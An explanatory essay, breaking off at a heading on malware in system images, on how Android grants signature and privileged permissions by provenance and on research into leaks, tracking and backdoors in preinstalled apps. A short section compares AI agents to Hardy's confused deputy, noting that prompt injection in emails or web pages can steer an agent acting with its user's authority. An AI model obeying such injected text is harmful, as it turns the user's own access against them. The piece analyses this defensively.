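# Signature and privileged permissions: trusting software by who signed or installed it, from Android to AI agents

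## App signing, permissions and the device maker's role

Google develops the Android operating system, and many companies build it into phones, tablets, televisions, watches and cars. Much of its source code is public as the Android Open Source Project, which device makers can modify and ship. Users install some apps themselves, usually from a store such as Google Play, and the device maker installs others before sale. Some apps can do things that others cannot, such as adding or removing other apps. Android decides whether to grant many of the strongest powers without prompting the user, based on the app's provenance, meaning who signed it, who installed it and through which channel.

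### Separate apps and their permissions

Android runs each app in its own process and gives it its own user ID, a number that older Unix systems used to tell human users apart. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses these IDs to keep apps away from each other's data. If an app tries to read another app's files or dial the phone, the kernel stops it because its user ID lacks the privileges, as the Android Open Source Project explains in *Application Sandbox*. The same restrictions apply to apps that come with the operating system, so a preinstalled dialler needs extra privileges before it can make calls.

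An Android permission is a named right to use a protected function. An app lists the permissions it wants in its manifest, a file inside the app package, but listing a permission does not guarantee that the app will get it. When an app asks the location service for the phone's position, for example, the service looks up the app's user ID and refuses the request if that ID does not hold the permission. The service does the checking because the system cannot trust any app's code to enforce its own limits, according to *Android permissions for system developers*, a guide for people who build Android itself, hosted by AICP, a community version of the system.

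Android grants permissions in three ways. It gives "normal" permissions automatically to any app that lists them; the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions* gives the example of setting the wallpaper. For "dangerous" permissions, such as reading the calendar, the system asks the user, and since Android 6.0 it has asked in a pop-up while the app is running. (For a few especially powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps, the user flips a switch in the settings instead.) The third way depends on the app's origin. According to Google's *Permissions on Android*, the system grants a signature permission only to an app signed with the same certificate as the app or operating system that defined the permission, and the user sees no dialog. Privileged permissions work similarly but are also available to certain preinstalled apps that the device maker has listed.

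According to the guide that AICP hosts, the system leaves the user out of these decisions because asking makes no sense for some functions, and because people often choose badly when asked at the wrong moment and without context. For example, Android's own package installer requests a permission called MANAGE_APP_OPS_MODES, and few phone owners could say whether the installer should have it.

Sometimes the rule also protects the user directly. An autofill service, which fills in passwords and addresses, can require a signature permission from anything that connects to it. Only the system holds that permission, so no other app can connect and take the passwords. Asking the user to approve other apps would only give those apps a way to connect.

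Still, this arrangement is in tension with Android's stated principle of multi-party consent. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) describes a system in which "an action should only happen if all involved parties consent to it", and it counts users among those parties, along with app developers, content producers, service providers and employers. Yet nobody asks the user to consent to a specific signature permission. At most, the user gave general consent by buying the phone or installing the app.

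### What a signature proves

Before releasing an Android app, a developer generates a pair of keys. The private key, which the developer keeps secret, is the signing key. The public key goes into a certificate included with the app. To sign the app, the developer's tools compute a hash, a short digest that changes if the file changes, and use the private key to produce a signature over it. When someone installs the app, the phone recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If someone else has altered the file since it was signed, the check fails and the app isn't installed. According to the Android Open Source Project, the signing scheme introduced in Android 7.0 protects the whole file except the block that holds the signature. The original scheme left some parts unprotected.

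A month later the company releases version 2. Android checks that it was signed with the same key as the version already on the phone, then lets it replace that version and take over its data, including the user's notes. A thief might add spyware to the app and offer it as version 3. If the thief keeps the old signature, the hash reveals the change. If the thief signs the file with another key, that key does not match the installed app's, and Android refuses the update. This works without anyone, including Google, knowing who the company is. But it ties the company to its key for a long time. Google recommends that signing keys stay valid for at least 25 years, as Meng, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026).

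The same comparison can link two different apps. If the company adds a reminders app, it can define a signature permission in the notes app for reading notes and sign both apps with the same key. The reminders app then gets access without a dialog. This carries little risk, because the company's software already had the notes. The risk is greater when the operating system defines the permission, because the permission then protects things that belong to the user or to every other app on the phone, and a certificate match gives access to all of them at once.

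A valid signature shows that a file is unaltered since signing, and a match shows that the same key signed two files. Neither shows who holds the key. On the web, a browser expects an outside body, a certificate authority, to have confirmed that a certificate belongs to the site presenting it. Android has no such step for apps. Developers issue their own certificates, which *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016) says "do not imply any validation of the identity of the developer". The name in the certificate is whatever the developer typed. The Android Open Source Project's *Sign builds for release* uses an example certificate for Yoyodyne, Inc., of San Narciso, California, a fictional company and town from Thomas Pynchon's novels.

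A signature also doesn't show what the code does, so spyware signed by its developer passes the check like any other signed app. The Android Open Source Project argues that signing lets Google Play hold developers accountable for how their apps behave, but that accountability comes only after an app has misbehaved, and it depends on the store being able to find the developer. Anyone who obtains a leaked key can also sign apps as its owner, and the phone's check can't distinguish those apps from the owner's.

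Google has recently begun to check developers' identities through a separate process called developer verification. A developer proves their identity to Google, then enters the app's package name (its unique name on Android) and the fingerprint of its certificate. If the name is already in use, the developer must also sign a test file to show that they hold the private key. When several developers use the same package name, priority goes to the one whose key accounts for more than half of known installs, according to Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*. None of these steps examines what the app does. The stated aim, in Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), is to stop people from releasing harmful apps anonymously.

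Android's developer verification requirement took effect on September 30, 2026, at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that Google will start extending it to every country in January 2027, and to every source of apps over the following months. Registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Experienced users will still be able to install unregistered apps through a longer process, and students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing government ID. For most apps, then, a company will know the name of the developer who holds the signing key. The certificate will still be self-issued, and verification determines how easily an app installs, not what it may do afterwards.

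### The device maker and the platform key

The device maker, which many sources call the OEM (original equipment manufacturer), builds the phone and prepares its software. It delivers that software as images, files that each hold the full contents of one partition, or section, of the phone's storage. The Android Open Source Project's *Partitions overview* lists more than a dozen partitions. The system partition holds the main operating system, the product and vendor partitions hold additions for a particular product or its hardware, and the userdata partition holds the apps and data the user adds. "System image" here means the part the maker supplies.

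In normal use the phone does not write to the system partition, and it accepts only system updates signed with a key it already trusts. A file's location can therefore be evidence of its origin. If an app is in the system image, the device maker or someone the maker authorized put it there.

*FirmwareDroid* (Sutter, 2021) analysed more than 900,000 preinstalled apps from 5,931 archives of Android system software, about 150 per archive. According to Sutter, preinstalled apps usually have more privileges than ordinary ones, and the user cannot remove them without rooting the phone, that is, taking administrative control of it. Most are in one of two directories, app and priv-app, and those in a priv-app directory are privileged apps, eligible for privileged permissions. The device maker need not have written them. The guide hosted by AICP warns that a privileged app "can be really any app",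 including one from an outside company, and says that installing such apps as privileged is common though not advisable. The main limit on privileged apps is the allowlist, a file in which the maker must name each one and the privileged permissions it may hold.

The device maker also holds the signing keys. Android's public source code includes test keys for signing the system's own apps. Anyone could use these to sign an app that replaces part of the system, so the Android Open Source Project tells each maker to generate its own keys before releasing a device. One of these is the platform key, which signs the core of the system, including a package named "android". That package runs under a "highly privileged user id" and holds permissions to access user data, according to a statement by Łukasz Siewierski, a reverse engineer on Google's Android security team, that Techzine quoted.

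An app with the same certificate as the "android" package is a platform-signed app, even if it did not come with the device, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Signature permission allowlist*. Google writes the standard list of system permissions and marks some of them as signature permissions, but on a given phone the certificate that unlocks them belongs to the phone's maker. The maker can write a new app, sign it with the platform key and make it eligible for permissions that an outside developer's app could not normally get. Signing with that key does not make the app eligible for them on another maker's phones.

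An app's origin can mean either that the device maker signed it with the platform key or that the maker chose to include it in the priv-app directory. In the second case, someone else may have written all of the app.

### The confused deputy

A trusted program can do harm on someone else's behalf even when its origin is genuine and its author is honest. The classic account is *The Confused Deputy* (1988) by Norm Hardy, an engineer at Key Logic. It describes, with slight changes, events at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

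Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. One user learned that the company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL, and gave the compiler that name for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the output overwrote the billing records.

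The compiler had the right to write to that file, but the user did not. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler the licence.

The obvious fixes did not work. The compiler could not refuse all names in SYSX, because some users had a legitimate reason to write there, and checking only for BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for the program to declare which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a particular file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the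 billing file would have no token for it. Hardy had a stake in the argument, since Key Logic sold a system built on capabilities, but his account of the problem does not depend on capabilities being the right solution.

The compiler closely resembled a privileged Android app. It came from the machine's operator, was stored in a system directory and held extra rights partly because of that location. It would have passed a provenance check. Android's permission check has the same limitation, because the receiving service gets the user ID of the app that called it but not the identity of whoever prompted the call. If a preinstalled app with strong permissions takes requests from any other app, it can let other apps use those permissions without its maker intending it.

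### From apps to agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by finding a free evening in a calendar and then booking a table. Each action the agent asks a piece of software to perform is a tool call, and a first-party tool is one from the same company as the agent or the platform it runs on. The agent is designed to act as a deputy, holding its user's authority while it reads emails and web pages from strangers. Instructions hidden in that text (prompt injection) can steer the agent much as a file name steered Tymshare's compiler.

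An AI agent that asked the user before every step would be nearly useless, and it is tempting to skip asking when a tool carries a familiar vendor's name. Android's designers faced a similar choice when they decided which apps could have their permissions without a dialog. Both cases raise the question of which checks someone can justifiably skip because they know where the code came from.

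## The grant rule from 2008 to 2018: same signer, system partition, then a named list

Since its first release in 2008, Android has decided some permissions by where an app came from. At first, an app qualified for the strongest ones if it had the right signature or was anywhere in the system image. Google limited the system-image condition to apps in one directory in 2013, then in 2017 and 2018 to permissions that the device maker had listed for each app. It barely changed the signature condition over the same period.

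### The same key or the same system image

An app that defines a permission also sets its protection level, which determines how the system handles requests for it. Early Android had four levels: "normal", "dangerous", "signature" and "signatureOrSystem". According to the Android Developers reference page *permission element*, "signature" required the requesting app to be signed with the same certificate as the app that defined the permission, while "signatureOrSystem" also accepted any app in the system image.

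Android granted or refused a permission when the user installed the app, according to *System Permissions*, an Android Developers guide from before Android 6.0. If the permission was refused, the app could still run, but the protected function failed without prompting the user.

Google's engineers edited the grant code in 2013 and 2016, and the lines they started from show how the system handled a request for a signatureOrSystem permission:

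1. It compared the app's certificate with that of the app that defined the permission. If they matched, it granted the permission.
2. It compared the app's certificate with that of the "android" package, which carries the platform key's signature. A match here was also enough.
3. It checked whether the app was in the system image. If so, it granted the permission.
4. Otherwise it refused.

For a plain signature permission, the system skipped the third step.

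The reference page mentions only the certificate of the defining app. It omits the second step, which gives platform-signed apps access to signature permissions defined by other companies as well as those of the operating system. Suppose a bank defines a signature permission so that its two apps can exchange account data. According to the page, only the bank's own apps can hold it, but the code also grants it to any platform-signed app that requests it. Google engineer Fyodor Kupolov kept the second step when he added a new check in 2016, in *Control privileged permissions for priv-apps*.

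The third step accepted any app in the system image so that different vendors' apps could share features without sharing a signing key. The reference page advised developers to avoid signatureOrSystem, because a signature was enough for most purposes. It reserved the option for cases where several vendors build apps into one system image and those apps have to share features. Suppose a chip company supplies the software for internet calls and the phone maker supplies the dialler. With signature permissions alone, the two companies would have to sign with the same key, and then either could sign as the other.

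The rule also let in every other app in the system image, so a bundled game qualified just as the dialler did. Other parts of Android also granted access based on where an app was installed, as the old code in the Android Open Source Project's *Some system apps are more system than others* shows. The account manager, which holds login tokens for the user's online accounts, would release a token to any app in the system image, as well as to an app that managed that type of account or had an explicit grant.

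Apps with the same signature can also share a user ID. If two of them name the same shared user ID in their manifests, Android assigns it to both and treats them as one application for security purposes. They can read each other's files, and a permission held by one also works for the other.

The system has its own shared user ID. A device maker can run an app under that ID by signing it with the platform key and adding one line to its manifest. According to Simmonds (2025), in *Writing Android system apps for Android 13 and later*, the app can then behave like the system server, the process that runs Android's core services. In the original design, processes with that ID were exempt from all permission checks. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), Google's own account of the design, describes this exemption as one of the design's shortcomings.

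### The priv-app directory

Android 4.4, released in late 2013, broke an app called BetterBatteryStats. The app needed a permission to read detailed battery statistics, and Google had raised that permission from dangerous to signatureOrSystem. Its developer, Sven Knispel, tried copying the app into his phone's system partition, where the third step should have let it through, but the app still didn't get the permission. In *Change in the definition of BATTERY_STATS permission and impact on apps*, a thread on a public mailing list, Knight (2013) and Knispel asked why the permission had changed. Dianne Hackborn, a Google engineer, didn't answer that question, but she explained that copying the app had failed because it now had to be in a new directory, /system/priv-app. Google was "no longer giving blanket privilege to all apps in the system image".

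Google had replaced the test in the third step of the grant code, which now checked whether the app was in priv-app. The security reason given in the commit (the record of this edit to the source code) was that bundled apps can have flaws, and an attacker who exploits one may reach the functions that the app's permissions protect. With fewer eligible apps, attackers have fewer useful targets. A developer called Yong (2013) asked in *What's the difference of /system/app/ and /system/priv-app in Kitkat?* which apps belonged in the new directory. The engineer Christopher Tate replied with another reason, that the change gave the manufacturer more control over bundled software's access to sensitive permissions. Both reasons imply that a place in the system image is weak evidence that an app deserves strong powers.

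The same commit marked eleven of Android's own components as privileged, including the lock screen and the app that stores the phone's settings. All eleven were already signed with the platform key, so they qualified at the second step anyway. The new directory mattered for bundled apps signed with other keys, many of them made by outside companies. In *Update install-permission logic to use new FLAG_PRIVILEGED*, Tate calls privileged status a "build-time grant", meaning that the phone's maker decides while assembling the system image, before the phone has an owner.

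Updates complicate this, because a store can update an app that came with the phone. The original file stays in the read-only partition, while the phone runs the newer copy from the partition for user data. The phone's maker never chose to include that copy, so Android limits what it can gain from the original's location. A privileged app cannot gain new privileged permissions through an update, and Tate stresses in *Fix permission privilege w.r.t. updated system apps* that this is intentional. An update can still use the old permissions for new purposes, chosen by whoever holds the app's signing key.

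The change in Android 4.4 made the word "system" in signatureOrSystem misleading. Hackborn's *Add new "preinstalled" permission flag* replaced it with "privileged", so the level became signature|privileged, where the bar means "or". Google's current *permission element* page lists signatureOrSystem as an old synonym, deprecated in Android 6.0. An app that still uses the old name gets the narrower rule.

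Hackborn's commit also kept a version of the old, broad grant by adding a flag, "preinstalled", which makes a permission available to every app in the system image. The grant now covers only permissions that someone has chosen to flag this way. Without such a flag, a preinstalled app outside priv-app has little advantage over a downloaded one. On the Android system that Simmonds examined, the preinstalled clock ran under the security label "untrusted_app", the same label that store apps get.

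### Permissions granted by name

An app in priv-app still received every privileged permission it requested. Kupolov's 2016 commit ended that. When an app in a priv-app directory requests a privileged permission that the "android" package defines, the system first checks whether the maker's allowlist includes that permission for that app. If it doesn't, the system denies the permission. If it does, the system moves on to the older steps, which grant the permission based on the app's signature or location.

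The system consults the list before it compares certificates, so even a platform-signed app in priv-app needs an entry. This order is deliberate, as Zhang wrote in *Fix privapp permission allowlisting* that the list "should always be enforced first".

Google phased the rule in. *Log when priv permission is not whitelisted* (Kupolov, November 2016) made the system log unlisted permissions, with enforcement to follow later. Android 8.0 let makers grant privileged permissions by name, and even an app in priv-app did not get a permission without an entry for it. Android 9 required makers to grant or deny every privileged permission that a privileged app requests. If any is left undecided, the device does not boot, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Privileged permission allowlist*.

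The lists are XML files in a directory called etc/permissions. An entry for an invented setup app might look like this:

```xml
<privapp-permissions package="com.example.setup">
    <permission name="android.permission.INSTALL_PACKAGES"/>
    <deny-permission name="android.permission.REBOOT"/>
</privapp-permissions>
```

The first inner line grants the setup app permission to install other apps, and the second denies it permission to restart the phone. An app doesn't get a permission that is either denied or left out, but only an omission counts as a violation. The check, which appears in Kupolov's *Only log a warning if it's an actual violation*, covers apps as they are in the system image but not updated copies, so the phone still starts if a store update requests an unlisted permission.

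Refusing to boot is a drastic response to a missing entry, but it makes the omission impossible to overlook. Under Android 8, a missing entry might show up only as a feature that did not work. Google's own engineers have also left out required entries. In *Add compat change permissions to privapp list for intentresolver*, Casey added entries for one of Android's components after automated tests showed that devices would not boot without them.

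Kupolov's first list covered 29 of Android's own packages. The package for transferring files over USB had one permission, to manage USB. The shell, which developers use to control a phone from a computer, had 37, including permissions to install apps and read the screen. The list also gave the app that receives emergency alerts a permission to act across the phone's users. The Android Open Source Project now uses that app and permission to show makers how to write a denial.

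Each list covers only apps on its own partition, so a file on the product partition cannot grant anything to an app on the system partition. This matters because different companies can supply different partitions. Park's *Support privileged vendor apps* allowed privileged apps on the vendor partition so that chip-specific software could move there, leaving the system partition more generic. A vendor can list its own apps but not those on the system partition. Ganov's *Add new OEM permission flavor* set up similar lists for the device maker's separate partition.

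Park's commit also limited what a vendor's list could do. Even a privileged, listed app on the vendor partition can get a permission that Android itself defines only if the permission's definition includes a flag called "vendor-privileged". Park tested this with a vendor app that requested two permissions. The app received the one for connecting to internet calling services but not the other.

Google makes the lists binding through the Android Open Source Project's Compatibility Definition Document, the specification that a device must meet to count as Android. An earlier version limited privileged permissions to apps in an approved directory. A later requirement, C-0-2 in *9.1. Permissions*, adds that each app may hold only the permissions listed for it. According to Kupolov, a device that does not enforce its list fails Google's compatibility tests.

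The rule has two gaps. First, companies can build devices from Android's public source code without asking Google, and those devices need not pass the tests. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that nobody has a complete register of them. Second, the requirement covers all privileged permissions, but the system checks the list only for those that the "android" package defines. If another app in the image defines a privileged permission, every app in priv-app can still get it by location alone.

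### Why the system does not ask the user

Mayrhofer and colleagues divide Android permissions into five classes in order of severity. The user's role in granting permissions grows through the first three classes, but the user has no role in granting the two most severe, privileged and signature permissions.

Part of the reason is that users would have little basis for judging a request to configure the phone's network interfaces, for example. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that people stop noticing prompts that appear too often, and argue that an operating system must not pass a difficult problem on to its user. The Android Open Source Project's *App security* likewise says that apps in the core system or bundled by the maker do not ask the user for permissions, "to avoid user confusion".

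That explanation once covered ordinary permissions too. When Android showed permissions at installation, bundled apps skipped that screen, even for access to things like contacts. The compatibility rules now forbid device makers from giving a preinstalled app a dangerous permission unless the user can consent before the app uses it, with an exception for an app that is the default for the task. So the risk of confusing users no longer justifies letting bundled apps skip consent for permissions users can understand, though it is a stronger reason for network interfaces.

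Another reason is that the parts of an operating system have to work together. System apps need deeper integration than regular ones, according to Google's internal guide to permissions (Moltmann, *Merge "Suggested additions to permissions docs" into rvc-dev*). Android's phone app, for example, needs to change the state of the phone's mobile connection, and calls might not work if the owner refused it that permission. A prompt offers no real choice when refusing would break the product. But this justifies skipping the prompt only for components the phone needs, and a priv-app directory can hold many that it doesn't need.

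The designers can also argue that the device maker already controls everything. It supplies the kernel and the permission system, so a user's refusal holds only because the maker's code enforces it. Mayrhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the platform could be considered "omniscient" if seen as a single entity. They prefer to see it as many components that limit one another, but admit that some still have more power than this ideal allows.

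Their preferred view makes it harder to justify skipping the user's consent. If each component is a separate party that others must restrain, the maker's control of the kernel doesn't justify letting a bundled app install software. The allowlist does restrain bundled apps, but the maker decides what goes on it.

The model also gives the device maker no separate role. It normally requires the user, the platform and the developer to agree. When a maker writes an app, signs it with the platform key and puts it in the system image, that company gives both the platform's consent and the developer's. Mayrhofer and colleagues allow that fewer parties may be enough when someone uses only the operating system's own services, without additional apps. That describes the settings app well, but not another company's app that the maker has bundled.

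### One permission and four apps

The permission INSTALL_PACKAGES, which lets an app install others, shows how the rules differ. The core package defines it as signature|privileged, formerly signatureOrSystem. Suppose four apps request it:

- A repair tool has the platform key's signature. The maker offers it for download, and the user installs it.
- A setup app comes from a partner company and has that company's signature. The maker puts it in priv-app and lists it for this permission.
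- A backup app comes from another partner and is also in priv-app, but the maker has not listed it for this permission.
- A file manager comes from a store and has its own developer's signature.

Android had no priv-app directory before version 4.4, so the setup and backup apps were in the system image without a separate directory for privileged apps, and it had no permission allowlists before version 8.0.

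| App | Up to Android 4.3 | Android 4.4 to 7 | Android 8 | Android 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair tool (platform-signed, user-installed) | Granted | Granted | Granted | Granted |
| Setup app (privileged, listed) | Granted | Granted | Granted | Granted |
| Backup app (privileged, unlisted) | Granted | Granted | Refused | Refused if the maker has denied it; otherwise the phone does not boot |
| File manager (from a store) | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

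The file manager never qualifies, even if the user agrees. Google's code checker marks such a request as an error while the developer is writing the app.

The directory introduced in Android 4.4 makes no difference to any of these four. It would have affected a bundled game in the ordinary app directory, which qualified for INSTALL_PACKAGES under Android 4.3 but not under 4.4.

The repair tool qualifies without being listed because the list applies only to apps in a priv-app directory. The tool is outside that directory, so the system just compares certificates and finds a match. If the maker moved the tool into priv-app and forgot to list it, the tool would lose the permission. From 2017, the rules were therefore stricter for a platform-signed app that the maker had preinstalled as privileged than for one that arrived later from elsewhere. This changed with Android 15. According to the Android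 Open Source Project, that version requires makers to list platform signature permissions for apps that are not part of the system.

### Who writes the list

The setup app and the backup app differ by one line in a file that the device maker writes. The maker may also gain from what the file contains, since it can be the developer of a listed app or have an agreement with that app's developer.

Under the compatibility requirement, a phone must have a list and follow it, but the requirement does not specify which apps should get which permissions. The Android Open Source Project's guidance is mostly about how to organise the lists. It suggests one file for the apps in Android's public source code and others for everything else, but leaves the arrangement to the maker. For a new device, it recommends running the system in a mode that logs every missing permission and adding those permissions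 to the lists. An engineer can get the phone to boot by granting whatever each app requests. Denying a permission would also satisfy the rule, but the engineer would then have to check whether the app still works.

Before Android 8.0, an app's presence in priv-app showed only that the maker considered it privileged. The lists now give each grant of a listed permission its own line in the system image, where researchers studying preinstalled software can read it. The phone's owner can do little with that information, because the lists are on a read-only partition.

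## What preinstalled software did with its permissions, 2011 to 2026

Researchers were examining system images by 2011, years before Android had allowlists. Since then they have found three problems in preinstalled software. Programmers left out checks, which let any app on the phone use a privileged app's permissions. Companies used preinstalled apps to collect data about phone buyers. Criminals got malware into system images before the phones went on sale. A maker can fix a missing check with an update, but a company that profits from the data has little reason to stop collecting it. A maker that doesn't know about the malware may sign it and ship it again.

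### Permissions left open to other apps

In *Systematic Detection of Capability Leaks in Stock Android Smartphones*, Grace, Zhou and colleagues (2012) searched eight phones from HTC, Motorola, Samsung and Google for confused deputies. For each preinstalled app that holds a strong permission, their tool, Woodpecker, lists the app's entry points, where other apps can send it requests, and follows the code from each one. The permission has leaked if any path leads to its use without a check on which app sent the request. The researchers confirmed each result by reading the code and, where they could, by running a test app on the phone.

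Woodpecker found that 11 of the 13 permissions it checked leaked on at least one phone, and one HTC model leaked eight. On the affected phones, an app with no permissions could record audio, send text messages to premium numbers or find the user's location. INSTALL_PACKAGES did not leak on any of the phones. On four phones, Woodpecker also found apps using permissions they had never requested but had acquired by sharing a user ID with another app from the same signer.

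The Samsung Epic 4G had a preinstalled app for erasing all the user's data. Normally, another system app sent it a message, and it showed a confirmation screen. If the user agreed, the app sent out a second message and erased the phone when it received that message back. It never checked who sent the second message, so any app could send one and skip the confirmation screen. No downloaded app could have obtained the permission to erase the phone directly.

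Google's two phones and a Motorola phone with software close to Google's had one minor leak each. Phones with more added software tended to have more leaks, but another Motorola model with 161 apps leaked four permissions, while an HTC model with 125 apps leaked six.

The same group at North Carolina State University then compared an older and a newer phone from each of five makers in *The impact of vendor customizations on Android security* (Wu, Grace and colleagues, 2013). The older phones averaged 22.4 vulnerabilities and the newer ones 18.4, according to NC State's *Many Android Vulnerabilities Can Be Traced to Manufacturer Modifications* (2013). On average, the makers' changes accounted for 60% of the vulnerabilities. The share was between 64% and 85% for every maker except Sony, as Tom's Guide reported in *Most Android Security Flaws Come from Phone-Maker Apps*. The researchers also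 found that 85% of the preloaded apps requested permissions they did not use.

*FirmScope* (Elsabagh, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) automated the search and extended it from ten phones to 2,017 system images from more than 100 makers, covering Android 4.0 to 9. The images contained 331,342 preinstalled apps. The tool looked for flaws that let another app or a remote attacker use a preinstalled app's powers without the user noticing. It found 850 distinct flaws, many of them in several images, and 77% of the images had at least one. When the researchers checked 400 of the results by hand, fewer than 9% were false alarms.

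About 92% of the flaws were in apps that device makers and their suppliers had added, and the rest were in Android's public source code. In Android 8 images, most of the flaws were in chip manufacturers' apps, and in some cases more than 19 phone brands had the same set of vulnerable apps.

One of the worst flaws was in SplendidCommandAgent, an app preinstalled on a range of Asus phones. It accepted a line of text from any other app and ran it as a command with system privileges. Like the compiler at Tymshare, it was genuine software from the machine's operator that used its privileges for any caller. An allowlist would not have prevented this, because it does not restrict which apps can have another app use its permissions for them.

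Another case is harder to attribute to carelessness. Elsabagh and colleagues found a pair of apps they call LovelyFont in images from nine makers, including 20 of the 55 Tecno images. The apps let the user change the phone's font, but they were hidden from the app menu. One regularly checked a remote server for commands. The other ran those commands with elevated privileges and also accepted commands from any other app on the phone. Code analysis can show that this channel existed, but not whether the developers meant to control people's phones or had built a crude way to maintain their product.

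Later studies found similar openings. *DEFInit* (2021) examined system routines that privileged apps can trigger and found 1,947, all added by phone makers, that were exposed to other apps in 259 firmware images. In *Security Evaluation of Android Apps in Budget African Mobile Devices* (2025), Diallo, Diop and colleagues extracted 1,544 apps from seven phones that cost less than $100 and found that 249 of the apps (16%) had an unprotected entry point whose code handled sensitive data. This test is looser than Woodpecker's, because a warranty screen that reads the phone's location counts as exposed if any app can open it, even if that app never receives the location.

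### Data collection by makers and their partners

*An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software* (Gamba, Rashed and colleagues, 2019) investigated which companies were behind preinstalled software. They could not buy enough phones for the study, so they published an app, Firmware Scanner, that copied preinstalled files from volunteers' phones. It collected 82,501 apps from 1,742 device models, sold under 214 brands to people in 130 countries. The researchers left out 321 phones whose owners might have altered the system. A second app, Lumen, recorded which servers apps contacted on the phones of about 20,400 people, and 1,055 of those apps were preinstalled.

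Only 9% of the preinstalled apps' package names appeared on Google Play, so the store's reviews and ratings did not cover most of the apps. Of the apps not on Google Play, 74% showed no sign of ever receiving updates.

Fifty-five packages requested more than 100 permissions each, and one of them, signed by the phone maker TCL, requested 145. The core "android" package requested 9 permissions on one Google-branded device and over 100 on most Samsung devices. A calculator on a Xiaomi phone requested access to the user's location.

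Gamba and colleagues also found 4,845 custom permissions, which apps define to control access to their own functions. These can let other apps bypass Android's standard permissions. Preinstalled apps on phones from seven brands offered other apps a permission tied to the location service of Baidu, a Chinese internet company. A developer who obtained it might learn the phone's location without Android's location permission, so the user would not see the usual dialog. Google Play does not show custom permissions to people choosing an app.

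The researchers used signing certificates to trace the companies involved. Facebook's certificates were on 123 app files on 939 devices, about two-thirds of them Samsung devices. Its packages were on phones from 24 brands, and users had complained that two of the packages downloaded other Facebook apps without being asked. A package from the advertising company Digital Turbine, found on phones sold by the American operator AT&T, recorded which apps people installed and removed. The researchers also found 87 apps that used permissions phone makers had defined for their own software, including apps from Facebook, Verizon, Spotify and the advertising company ironSource.

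This is mostly indirect evidence of commercial partnerships, because the contracts are private and developers can type any name into a certificate. The researchers found 115 certificates that gave only "Android" as the issuer. Other certificates named a well-known company, such as Google, that had certainly not signed the app. Phones from 21 brands had apps signed with debug certificates, which development tools create for testing.

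A correct certificate still does not identify everyone who wrote the code. Developers often build other companies' libraries into their apps, and a library can use all the permissions of the app that contains it. Of 806 preinstalled apps that contained Facebook's library, phone makers had signed 293 and Facebook only 98. The signature permissions that apps with advertising, analytics or social network libraries requested most often included reading the system's logs and installing packages. By signing such an app with the platform key, a phone maker can give an advertising company's code powers that the company could not get through an app store.

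The apps' use of this access is harder to measure than the access itself. Gamba and colleagues could analyse the code of about half the packages, and 22% of those contained code that read the phone's unique hardware number, which is useful for tracking. They then examined 158 suspicious apps by hand. Nearly all of those that could read personal data appeared to send it to other companies' servers.

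The most extreme was an update service from Redstone. It could collect about 50 kinds of data, including the phone's location, how many calls and texts the user made and how much they used each app, all linked to identifiers for the person and the device. It could also install apps silently. Under certain conditions, another app, from a well-known manufacturer, disabled 103 apps that test phones' performance and blocked 56 websites, mostly ones that review phones.

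Adups, a Shanghai company that supplies software for updating phones over the internet, became the best-known case. Researchers at the 2017 Black Hat security conference described a backdoor in its software on several phone models, including the BLU R1 HD. Amazon then dropped BLU phones from a promotional range for its Prime members. Gamba and colleagues later found the Adups updater on phones from 55 brands, sending personal data to Adups and outside advertising services. Elsabagh and colleagues found that a vulnerable version was among the main sources of flaws in Android 5 and 6, which meant that others could also misuse the software's permissions.

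The Adups updater was in the system image, and Adups itself had signed some copies. Android 5 and 6 did not check it against an allowlist. An allowlist might not have stopped it anyway, because an updater needs permission to install software, and a phone maker that wanted the updater would have granted that permission.

For a 2023 paper, Sutter and Bernhard Tellenbach searched 5,728 system images, containing 75,141 distinct apps, for advertising trackers, which are libraries that collect data about how people use an app. By the paper's own counts, 24,597 of 850,147 app files, or 2.9%, contained a tracker. The paper mistakenly gives the share as 20.53%, which is the sum of the percentages for seven sources of software.

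Neither figure describes typical phones, because the sample consists of Google's own system images and six community versions of Android. Sutter wanted files that he could verify, and many large phone makers do not publish theirs. Google's images had trackers in 11.7% of their apps, while GrapheneOS, a version that emphasises privacy, had none. More than 90% of the trackers were Google's own libraries, such as Firebase Analytics. The detection tool may recognise Google's libraries more easily than others, but the result still contrasts sharply with the earlier studies, in which Google's phones had the least careless code.

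Sutter's counts also show that users decide on few of the apps' permissions. Signature permissions made up 88% of those in their manifests, and dangerous permissions, which Android normally asks users to approve, made up under 4%.

The African study covers the kind of phone missing from Sutter's sample. All seven phones came from Transsion, whose brands Tecno, Infinix and itel had 51% of Africa's smartphone market in 2023. Diallo and colleagues found that 145 apps, or 9%, disclosed sensitive data such as the phone's location or hardware number. They counted writing the data to the phone's log or to the app's own storage as disclosure, even though the data may never have left the device.

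One app, called "statisticalsales", clearly did more, sending the phone's location, hardware number and SIM identifier to a remote server. The paper's abstract describes the recipient as an external third party, but the server in the code the paper reprints is on Transsion's own web domain. The app's name suggests that Transsion, the phone maker, wanted to know where its phones had been sold. That would explain collecting a rough location once, but it is a weak reason to take identifiers that can be used to track a person's phone.

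Diallo and colleagues also report that 33 apps installed software silently. They found installation commands in the apps' code but did not observe the apps installing anything, so this does not show that the apps installed software without the owner's knowledge. Some of the apps may have had a legitimate reason for these commands, since the phones came with an app store called Palm Store.

### Malware in the system image

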